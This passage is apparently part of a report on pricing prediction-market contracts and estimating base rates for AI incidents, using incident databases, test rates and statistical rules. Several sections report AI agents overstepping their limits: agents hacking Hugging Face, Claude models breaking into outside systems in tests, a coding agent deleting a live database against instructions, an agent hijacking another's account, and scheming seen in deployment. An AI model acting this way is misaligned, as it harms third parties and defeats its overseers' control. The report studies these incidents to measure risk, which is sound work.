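Some facts took longer to establish. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, later corrected the attack's duration and its description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected what it had said about the role of third parties. OpenAI's technical report and a 91-page outside analysis followed on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*. A contract that depends on details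 such as the size of the loss could therefore need a deadline well after the event.

The effect of a delay depends on how long the question runs. If a qualifying event is equally likely on any day of the year and takes L months to become public, a share 1 − L/12 of the year's events will be public before the year ends. With a ten-day delay, that share is 97 percent. The earliest of Claude's breaches took between three and four months to become public, and a delay of three and a half months would lower the share to 71 percent.

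A delay in disclosure excludes a larger share of incidents when a question covers a shorter period. If a question opens three weeks before its deadline and counts only events in that period, a ten-day delay means that only incidents in the first 52 percent of the period can count. With a delay of three and a half months, nothing that happens after mid-September can count towards a year-end deadline, so a price in October depends entirely on incidents that have already happened but are still secret.

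These delays come only from incidents that became public, so typical delays may be longer. IST points out that Hugging Face uses AI in its own defences, which may have made detection easier, and that a victim with weaker defences might have suffered more damage. The chance of disclosure can also change quickly. Axios says Anthropic and Meta both reported in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems. One public case may have prompted other companies to check their records or speak up.

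An exchange may refuse to count an event that happened before a contract's deadline but was disclosed after it. The company Strategy sold bitcoin in the last week of May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had contracts on whether Strategy would sell any by 31 May. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports that Polymarket announced the news had come out too late to count, which wiped out $3.8 million in bets from 1,838 accounts. One student who lost $35,000 protested that the rule was about whether Strategy sold by 31 May, "Not whether the world discovered it by May 31." Experienced traders defended the ruling because Polymarket had refused late information before, and because a contract might otherwise never settle.

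Under the same approach, an AI break-in on 28 December that became public on 2 January would not count for the old year. It wouldn't count for the new year either if the new year's contract also required the break-in to happen within the year. The AI Incident Database avoids this by filing events under the date they happened where it can, so its count for a year can keep rising after the year ends. A question can instead ask whether anyone will report such an event during the year, whenever it happened, as the December 2024 Metaculus question did with a shorter deadline. If incidents happen at a steady rate, late reports from the previous year then make up for this year's incidents that are reported after it ends. But the answer depends on when news comes out, which is not quite what a company assessing its risk for the year wants to know.

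### How exchanges settle unclear cases

A contract on an AI release shows that even a known event can be hard to classify. In March 2026, after *Fortune* reported on a leak about Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, Polymarket opened contracts on when the model would be released. *Claude Mythos released by…?* required a release to the general public and named Anthropic's official information as the main source. By June, people had traded nearly $3 million.

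On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that Polymarket then added a condition to count any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". The earlier rules had required Claude Mythos itself or a model with all the leaked features, and traders who had bet on other dates objected that Fable was much more limited. A later Polymarket contract, *Next Mythos-class model released by*, describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model, which suggests that Polymarket considered the condition met.

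Kalshi's parallel contract, as it appears in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, requires "A model called Mythos". Fable 5 doesn't qualify under a literal reading, so two contracts with nearly the same title could resolve differently after the same release. Kalshi's rules also name OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, presumably by mistake, since OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor.

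In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket settled the same event differently. Both had contracts on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show, with about $47 million traded on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared on stage, danced and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone. The law firm Steptoe recounts that Polymarket ruled this a performance and resolved yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used its discretion to settle at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for each yes contract and 74 cents for each no.

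The decomposition leaves out partial payouts of this kind, which can matter for a longshot. A 5 percent chance of a 26-cent settlement adds 1.3 cents to a contract's value, nearly half of a 3-cent price. A buyer can then justify paying 3 cents even if they think the chance of an outright yes is only 1.7 percent.

A low price can also come from traders misreading the rules. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Kalshi offered a contract on who would officially lead Venezuela on 1 June. For months, most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. In March a trader pointed out on Kalshi's forum that the rules were ambiguous and called this a "serious mispricing opportunity". In April Kalshi stated that if the contract ended that day, it would resolve to Maduro, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as president, and the price of his contracts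 jumped.

Kalshi decides how its own contracts resolve, but Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports Polymarket's figure that only 0.2 percent of contracts go to such a vote. The share is probably higher for contracts on AI incidents, which depend on words such as "autonomous" and "unauthorized".

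The voters may have a financial interest in the outcome. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis found that at least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in nearly one in five disputes over a year at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest holders usually controlled over half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation. Voters also pay a penalty if they end up in the minority, so they have a reason to vote for the answer they expect to win even if they read the rules differently. A trader estimating the chance that an AI break-in qualifies on Polymarket therefore has to predict how these voters will expect each other to vote.

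## How often autonomous AI failures are reported

A trader in an AI incident contract needs to predict how judges will rule and have some idea of how often such incidents happen. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened per unit of time or use. Several organisations and researchers publish incident counts, but their totals for autonomous failures by deployed systems range from one to possibly several hundred, mainly because they looked in different places. None of them measured exposure, the amount of use during which a failure could have happened, so their counts can't be turned into rates. The existing rates for AI agents come from tests.

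### General lists of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). Human editors check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement before adding it, which makes the records better but slower to appear (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Coverage also leans towards English-language media and high-profile events.

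The database counts incidents rather than reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) analysed it when it held 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, an average of 4.7 reports per incident. Human editors decide whether a new report describes an incident already listed.

Most of these incidents do not involve AI agents acting on their own. Examples in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) include a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI in US prisons to monitor inmates' calls. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) searched the database and other sources for failures of AI agents since 2023. They took 35 incidents from the database, less than 5 percent of the 744 it recorded from 2023 to 2025 alone. That percentage is a rough upper limit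 on the share of autonomous failures, because the 35 also include attacks on agents. The search left out physical robots and cases described in too little detail, so the limit applies only to well-documented failures of software agents.

The OECD's monitor has far higher totals because it collects news in many languages automatically. Stanford HAI reports a six-month average of 326 incidents a month, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. At the average pace, the monitor would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. A forecaster could therefore get very different base rates for "AI incidents" depending on which of these respectable lists they used.

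Neither total is a good measure of autonomous failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared the main lists and found that the AI Incident Database has only an optional label for autonomy, while the OECD's monitor doesn't explicitly record how an agent was involved. The monitor's categories therefore can't show what share of its incidents are autonomous failures by deployed systems.

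### Records of AI agents

Kumar and colleagues built their own registry to record these details. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged duplicates. Each record needs a working link and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. One person made or settled the original labels, and a second person checked all of them.

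Of the 487 records, 285 are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only 5 of these caused any real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks. The remaining 92 are safety failures, in which no attacker set off the event.

The system itself acted in 82 of those 92 cases. Subtracting the registry's figures for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents, leaves 44 cases that involved physical machines using other kinds of AI. The other 38 were autonomous failures by generative agents, and 34 of them harmed a real person or organisation. Those 34 make up 7 percent of the registry. The registry does not record whether a system was deployed, and real harm is only a rough substitute for that information because a test can also harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

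Telukunta and colleagues assembled a smaller corpus of 62 failures. They included a failure only if the system planned and used tools over several steps and the account explained how the failure happened. Language models coded the cases, and the first author settled disagreements. The choice of model noticeably affected the count. After a second company's model coded the same material, the researchers added 13 incidents they had previously left out and later removed one, which raised the total from 50 to 62.

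The 62 cases come mostly from deployed systems, but the study doesn't report how many were autonomous failures. It puts 52 of them in a category whose most common examples are attacks, such as people tricking agents into leaking data or transferring money. Under the definition used here, an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instructions counts as misuse rather than autonomous failure, so the autonomous share could be small.

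*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 incidents, made public between January 2025 and September 2026, in which an agent caused or attempted something outside the limits its operator had set. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, or about 5 percent, happened in deployment. It appears to be the July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

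The entry rule probably explains much of this low share. Bouke required a report from the developer, the evaluator, a government body or a regulator, and used press coverage only as supporting evidence. Developers and evaluators write reports when their tests go wrong. A person whose coding agent deletes their files is more likely to complain online, and that complaint would not qualify.

### Failures that users post online

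For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such complaints from the social network X. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its developers or users. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction or hiding something without an obvious conflicting goal.

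They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search found 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep unclear cases, then removed posts clearly unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420.

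Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score out of 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more. A score of 5 means there is clear evidence of the behaviour and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. After removing experiments and merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents.

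One agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Another lost access to a chat service and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. In the highest-scoring incident, the only one to get an 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used piece of software. None of the incidents was catastrophic, and most of the harm was minor or easy to undo, although some users permanently lost files.

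The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last. They compared this growth with two measures of how much people discussed the subject.

| Posts or incidents | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts left after the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

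So growing complaints about AI don't fully explain the rise, which is also far too large to be chance. But neither comparison measures how much people were using AI agents. Incidents rose about threefold relative to the number of screened posts, which could happen if the use of agents tripled and each agent misbehaved as often as before. Users may also have become more likely to post screenshots of what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

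The total of 698 incidents depends heavily on the minimum score for inclusion, which was 5. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 only 30.

Mistakes by the scoring model could also matter, because only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one screened post in 1,000, about 183 of the 895 that passed would be errors. On 52 posts that two experts had also scored, the model agreed with their consensus somewhat better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are far too few to detect an error that occurs once in 1,000. Such errors would not explain the growth, though, because a constant error rate would produce only 1.7 times as many mistakes in the last month as in the first.

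Some posts may also be fake or misleading. A screenshot is easy to edit, unlike a conversation behind a share link, which nobody can alter. Even a real screenshot can leave out the instructions that caused the behaviour. The scoring model gave lower scores to posts that showed signs of these problems, but nobody contacted every user to check.

The study is therefore strong evidence that several behaviours previously seen mainly in experiments also occur in ordinary use. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that. The study can't show how common the behaviours are, because people who had no trouble don't post about it, and neither do many who did.

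Nearly all 698 incidents come from deployed systems, but not all are autonomous failures. The agent that took over another's account clearly acted without authorization. A Gemini model wrongly treated a user's questions as a test and adjusted its answers, which may have harmed nobody and broken no rule. The study doesn't give a total for each kind.

### Why the counts can mislead

Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about AI failures, and laws often require reports only of serious cases. Williams and Scurrell therefore consider the AI Incident Database's totals severe underestimates, though they don't estimate how many cases are missing. Kumar and colleagues found duplicate reports of many events, but they point out that nobody can infer from duplicates how many other events went undisclosed.

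Failed attempts are especially easy to miss. In one experiment that Bouke describes, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only 3. If something similar happened in a company, outsiders might hear about the 3 successes but not the 20 failures. A list of reported incidents therefore depends as much on how well safeguards work as on how agents behave. The unreported failures matter less for a contract that pays only if a break-in succeeds, as long as the safeguards stay the same.

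Duplicate records, by contrast, inflate the count. The OECD's monitor has at least two records of the Hugging Face attack. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* names no developer. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* blames OpenAI's system and dates the attack to 22 July, which was the day after OpenAI's announcement and more than a week after the attack itself. An automated system could easily count these as separate events. The OECD page cited earlier for the correct dates is apparently a third record.

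Other compilers remove duplicates, and their figures show how common duplicates are. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidates (19 percent) into other records. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed 197 of 895 posts (22 percent), though these may include a few experiments as well as duplicates. They merged some posts because the posts involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, so they may also have combined separate incidents.

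Even without duplicates, there is more than one way to count incidents. Bouke lists the Hugging Face attack once, though about 700 agents took part. It has three entries for Anthropic's three break-ins, which the company announced together, but only one for several unauthorized acts in the UK government's tests. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting total has no clear unit. A forecaster estimating the chance of at least one break-in needs the number of separate occasions, while an insurer might care more about the number of victims.

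News coverage and disclosure by other companies also affect what gets reported. Of Bouke's 22 incidents, 17 became public between July and September 2026, in or after the month of the Hugging Face disclosure. At least one of them dated back to October 2025. A graph of disclosures would show a surge in summer 2026, but part of it would be older incidents that companies had only just found or decided to reveal.

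A single active researcher can also change the number of reported incidents. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, one independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Without that site's reports, the registry would have been noticeably smaller even though AI agents would have been no safer.

The records show different trends. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025. Telukunta and colleagues found 9 agent failures in 2024 and 37 in 2025, a fourfold rise. They found only 11 in the first seven months of 2026, about half the monthly pace of 2025, though they describe the record as accelerating. Late reporting may explain the drop. Meanwhile, incidents reported on X rose nearly fivefold in five months.

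Changes in definition can create a trend in the number of reported incidents. If editors start to accept near misses, or a new model counts more borderline cases as incidents, the number rises even if failures are no more frequent. A second model helped add 13 incidents to the corpus of agent failures, which shows how large this effect can be. Comparing two years therefore requires checking that the same rules applied to both.

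Aviation has dealt with the limits of incident reports for decades. In the United States, pilots and others can voluntarily report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA combines multiple reports of the same event but still warns that its reports can't be used to measure how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend. The reports do help people find hazards and learn from them. Lists of AI incidents are useful in the same way and have the same limits, and Kumar and colleagues state that their registry can't be used to calculate failure rates.

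### Rates from tests

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times the failure could have happened. Developers can count these opportunities in tests because they keep transcripts of the runs. Anthropic found the three break-ins among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

The three incidents amount to a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 runs. If the incidents are independent, the 95 percent interval is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, because three observed events are compatible with an expected number between about 0.6 and 8.8. The interval accounts for chance variation in the number of incidents, but not for mistakes in finding them or in choosing which runs to include.

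In August, Anthropic found more transcripts of tests with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Four incidents in 141,006 runs would be 2.8 per 100,000. The true figure is lower, because the additional transcripts also add to the number of runs. The extra incident hardly changes the estimate, but it shows that even a developer with full access to its own records can miss a case.

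The rate also depends on whether we count incidents or runs. According to IST, the first three incidents involved six runs, so counting runs doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four of those runs. These four attacks had a common cause, so the six runs provide less information than six independent ones would.

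It is harder to decide which runs to count in the denominator. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular, and at least three depended on an environment that had internet access by mistake. Runs without that mistake had much less opportunity to go wrong. If, for example, only 10,000 of the 141,006 runs had internet access by mistake, three incidents among them would be a rate of 30 per 100,000.

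The Next Web's headline figure of 481 million transcripts is a broader denominator. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, about 2,600 times lower than the first estimate, although both estimates count nearly the same events. If most of those transcripts came from models that had no way to reach an outside system, the lower rate is weak evidence of how often a model with access would break in.

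All these figures also come from unusual conditions. Claude's task was to hack into a practice target, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the models were deliberately running without their safeguards against hacking. Bouke reports that in the January case the model tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error prevented this, and it tried seven more times. An ordinary customer's agent usually has safeguards and isn't trying to hack anything, so its rate of break-ins per run is probably lower. But customers run agents far more often than testers do, and may use them in ways no test covers.

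The UK AI Security Institute also ran its tests without the developers' safeguards and deliberately gave the agents internet access. IST counts 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. You can't calculate a rate per run from this count alone, because one agent can take several unsanctioned actions in the same run. The split also doesn't show which model is safer, unless both had similar tasks and numbers of runs.

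Other experiments summarised by Bouke give rates from zero to more than half:

- In a study of whether longer reasoning makes agents less safe, no agent made an unauthorized tool call in 840 runs. The 95 percent interval is 0 to 0.4 percent.
- Under a strict set of permissions, agents attempted something that the system blocked in 33 percent of 2,051 trials.
- In an experiment with 1,200 runs, called the Missing Boundary study, the share of agents that crossed a limit varied from 0 to 55 percent. It depended on whether the researchers had weakened the agent's instructions and whether the environment gave it an opportunity.

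These experiments measure different things, so their average would be meaningless, but they show how much the rate depends on the situation. OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face case suggest the same. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An evaluation with more impossible tasks would presumably have produced more misbehaviour from the same models.

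Researchers also design many tests to provoke failures. They can use these tests to find out what an agent might do, but a failure rate of 55 percent in such a test does not predict how often the agent will fail in ordinary use.

### Rates for deployed systems

None of these records or reviews gives a comparable rate for AI agents in ordinary use. The scheming study found 319 incidents on X in its last month. For illustration, we can assume that the people who might have posted about a failure ran 100 million agent tasks that month. The failure rate would then be about 3 per million tasks if they posted about every failure, or about 3 per 1,000 if they posted about one in 1,000. Both the number of tasks and the share of failures that people post are unknown, so the data can't rule out either rate.

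Developers could narrow this down, because they know roughly how many tasks their agents carry out and could have people check a random sample of transcripts, subject to customers' privacy. A random sample would include failures that nobody noticed or posted about. It would have to be large, because finding no failures in 10,000 tasks would still be compatible with a rate of nearly 4 in 10,000. At 100 million tasks a month, that rate could mean tens of thousands of failures every month.

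Driverless cars are easier to assess because companies can log every mile and calculate crashes per mile. A crash is also usually easier to recognise than an unauthorized act by a software agent. If a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles, its rate is 2 per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.2 to 3.1. If it has 20 crashes in 100 million miles, its rate is 0.2 per million miles. A list of the crashes would look the same in both cases. For the same reason, the 44 records of physical machines in the registry by Kumar and colleagues aren't enough to tell whether such machines are safe.

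Crash rates for driverless cars can include crashes that other drivers caused, and a fleet that avoids motorways or snow isn't comparable with drivers who don't. These rates also can't be used to estimate how often coding agents break into other systems, since a mile of driving has little in common with a software agent's task. But agent developers could copy the practice of publishing the amount of use alongside the failures.

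In the table, "none" means the source gives no figure from which to calculate a rate. The intervals are 95 percent intervals and assume independent events.

| Source | What is counted | Exposure | Rate | Deployed or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, from Stanford HAI | 362 incidents of all kinds in 2025 | Unknown | None | Mostly deployed |
| OECD monitor, from Stanford HAI | 326 incidents of all kinds a month | Unknown | None | Both |
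| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records, including 34 harmful autonomous failures by generative agents | Unknown | None | Both |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 failures of AI agents, including attacks | Unknown | None | Mostly deployed |
| Bouke | 22 incidents of agents exceeding their limits | Unknown | None | 1 deployed, 21 in tests or training |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 scheming-related incidents in five months | Unknown | None | Deployed |
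| Anthropic, first review | 3 incidents of unauthorized access | 141,006 runs | 2.1 per 100,000 runs (0.4 to 6.2) | Test, safeguards off |
| UK government tests, from IST | 17 unsanctioned actions | Not given | None | Test, safeguards off |
| Reasoning study, from Bouke | 0 unauthorized tool calls | 840 runs | 0 percent (0 to 0.4) | Test |
| Strict-permissions study, from Bouke | Trials with a blocked action | 2,051 trials | 33 percent | Test |
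| Missing Boundary study, from Bouke | Runs in which an agent crossed a limit | 1,200 runs | 0 to 55 percent, depending on conditions | Test |

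## From past incidents to a probability for the coming year

Anthropic's 3 break-ins in 141,006 test runs give a rate, but a trader or insurer needs a probability for a stated period. The usual way to get one is the formula used earlier for unauthorized acts, which comes from the Poisson model and assumes independent incidents at a constant average rate. If μ is the expected number of incidents (the rate multiplied by the planned exposure), the chance of at least one is

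1 − e^(−μ).

When μ, the expected number of incidents, is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one incident. For example, 0.0305 expected incidents correspond to a 3 percent chance. At Anthropic's rate, a tester would have a 3 percent chance of seeing at least one incident in about 1,430 runs.

| Runs | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one | Same, using the 95 percent interval for the rate |
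|---|---|---|---|
| 1,430 | 0.03 | 3 percent | 0.6 to 8.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 19 percent | 4 to 46 percent |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 88 percent | 36 to 99.8 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | Nearly 100 percent | 98.8 to nearly 100 percent |

A million runs like these would make an incident nearly certain, even at the lowest rate in the interval. But ordinary runs may be very different. Anthropic reports that each run involved in the incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent that spends ten minutes on a customer's spreadsheet has far less opportunity to go wrong, so a rate per hour might apply better to ordinary runs than a rate per run. Calculating the hourly rate would require the total hours of all 141,006 runs.

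Seismologists also use a constant rate as an approximation if they don't know when a fault last slipped. *Time-dependent renewal-model probabilities when date of last earthquake is unknown* (2015) compares this with a model in which the risk depends on the time since the last earthquake. For typical faults, the constant rate gives noticeably lower probabilities only when the forecast covers more than about a fifth of the average gap between earthquakes. For AI incidents, assuming that incidents are independent is probably a bigger problem.

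### When one fault causes several incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the internet access in all three cases to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. If we count the three incidents as one event because they share this cause, there was one event in 141,006 runs. The 95 percent interval for the rate is then 0.02 to 4 per 100,000 runs, compared with 0.4 to 6.2 if we count three independent incidents.

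Dependence also changes the chance of any incident. Bouke gives limits for a group of agents that each have the same chance of escaping their restrictions. The chance that at least one escapes can't be lower than the chance for a single agent, or higher than that chance multiplied by the number of agents. For 10,000 runs at Anthropic's rate, the limits are 0.002 percent and 21 percent. Independence gives 19 percent, close to the upper limit. The lower limit applies if an escape happens either in every run or in none.

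Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose a supplier of test environments has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving internet access open by mistake, and that this mistake leads to two break-ins on average. The expected number is 0.2 a year, for which the Poisson formula gives an 18 percent chance of at least one break-in. But break-ins can happen only in the one year in ten when access is left open, so the true chance is 0.1 × (1 − e^(−2)), or 8.6 percent.

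A forecaster who ignores the shared cause therefore puts the chance of any break-in at about twice what it should be. They also put the chance of several in one year at 1.8 percent, when it is 5.9 percent. They would overprice a contract that pays on the first break-in and underprice an insurance policy that covers all of them.

### Events that have never happened

If the past count is zero, the estimated rate is zero too, which would make the event impossible. Doctors have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons. After n cases without the event, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the probability at which n cases in a row without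 the event would have a 5 percent chance of occurring.

The shortcut is meant for more than 30 cases. If AI agents have been in use for five years without causing a billion-dollar loss, the exact upper bound on the yearly probability is 45 percent. The bound would fall to 3 percent after 99 years without such a loss, which is also the number of consecutive "no" outcomes needed to reject a 3 percent forecast.

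An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder. The paper's best estimate of that rate, based on medical advice and the test's record, gave 5.3 percent. The upper bound was meant to be conservative, but it made the danger look about a third as large. A company could similarly underestimate the danger when a system that monitors its AI agents raises its first alarm.

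To estimate the probability, a forecaster has to start with an assumption and update it on the clean record. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without the event, it gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + 2). The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more initial weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/(n + 1). After five clean years, the two methods give 14 and 8 percent. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that this gap is a reason for doubt, because statisticians use both assumptions to express ignorance.

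The result of Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. Applied to 60 clean months instead of five clean years, the rule gives 16.4 percent for the next twelve months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence by modelling events in continuous time. After T years without an event, its formula puts the chance of at least one in the next t years at t/(T + t). After five clean years, the chance for the next year is therefore 1 in 6.

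The biologist J. B. S. Haldane allowed for the possibility that an event can't happen at all. If we start by giving that possibility a 50 percent chance, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) puts the chance of an incident in the next year at 1/(n + 2)² after n years without one. After five such years, the chance is about 2 percent.

| Rule | Chance after five clean years | Clean years needed to reach 3 percent |
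|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 14 percent | About 31 |
| Jeffreys | 8 percent | About 16 |
| Sevilla and Erdil | 17 percent | About 32 |
| Haldane | 2 percent | About 4 |

Every row uses the same record, so the differences come entirely from the starting assumptions. Haldane's assumption is hard to defend here, because few people would give even odds that an AI agent can never cause a billion-dollar loss. Laplace's is also hard to defend. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on LessWrong, points out that it gives any event a 50 percent chance in its first year, including a nuclear war in 1950 or the collapse of a new London skyscraper.

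The post's remedy is to base the first-year chance, 1/M, on similar cases. After N years without an incident, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + M). (The post prints 1/(N + M + 2), but its footnote implies 1/(N + M), which matches Laplace's rule when M is 2.) Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, took a similar approach to forecasting when human-level AI would arrive.

With this method, a forecaster who starts at 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent, reaches 3 percent after five clean years, a drop of only about half a percentage point. Someone who started at 10 percent would still be at 6.7 percent. A 3 percent estimate based on a short clean record therefore depends mostly on whatever justified the starting figure.

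A starting estimate can come from a similar case whose risk is already known. In a medical example, Winkler and colleagues consider a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 percent, but the old agent's known risk was only 0.15 percent. Starting from that known risk, with considerable uncertainty around it, they estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022 percent. If they had given the starting figure as much weight as data from 5,000 patients, the estimate would be 0.145 percent. People who agree on the comparison can therefore still reach different estimates if they disagree about how closely the new case resembles the old one.

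### Choosing the comparison

A billion-dollar loss caused by an AI agent could belong to several classes of past events, and each would give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. They have usually treated it as a problem for the frequency view of probability, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main views, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief, have their own versions of it.

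Using the class that takes all the relevant evidence into account means deciding what is relevant, and Hájek (2023) remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that this already requires probabilities. For example, someone deciding whether an AI agent's break-in belongs with ordinary cyberattacks has to ask whether the agent's involvement changes the chance of a huge loss, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to reveal. More data doesn't fully solve this. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* notes that no finite amount of data is enough to check a class against every possible way of dividing it up.

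The following counts cover well-known cases and rely on common loss estimates, so a systematic search might find more cases.

At least three cyberattacks cost over a billion dollars between 2016 and 2025: the NotPetya malware in 2017, the attack on the US payment processor Change Healthcare in 2024 and the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. Three in ten years is a rate of 0.3 a year, which gives a 26 percent chance of at least one in a given year.

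For software failures, the clearest case in the same decade is the faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. One event in ten years gives a yearly chance of 9.5 percent. Software also contributed to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company many billions of dollars. Counting the crashes as a second event raises the yearly chance to 18 percent.

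Nuclear power is a natural example to use when estimating the chance of a new technology's first large accident. The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened in 1954, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which cost about a billion dollars to clean up, happened in 1979. One such accident in 25 years gives a 3.9 percent chance per year. This choice of example is biased, because nuclear power comes to mind partly due to its accidents, and technologies that never had one are easy to overlook.

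The figures for cyberattacks and software failures cover all causes, so a forecaster has to multiply each rate by the share of incidents that AI agents will cause on their own. People directed all three of the cyberattacks, and the CrowdStrike failure didn't involve an AI agent, so past incidents are little help in estimating that share. The table uses two assumed values, 1 in 20 and 1 in 4.

| Reference class | Events per year | Chance if AI agents cause 1 in 20 | Chance if AI agents cause 1 in 4 |
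|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber disasters | 0.3 | 1.5 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Software failures | 0.1 | 0.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| First large accident of a new technology | 0.04 | 3.9 percent | 3.9 percent |

The answers range from 0.5 to 7.2 percent, so 1, 3 and 6 percent all fall inside the range. A forecaster who reports one row's answer to a decimal place hides most of the uncertainty. The share matters as much as the class, since moving the share from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 changes the answer about fivefold.

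Even if you call the result a personal belief, you still have to choose a reference class. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a belief about a single case. One such consideration here is that two of the three classes describe technologies that had been in wide use for decades, whereas AI agents are new and their use is growing fast.

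### When the rate is growing

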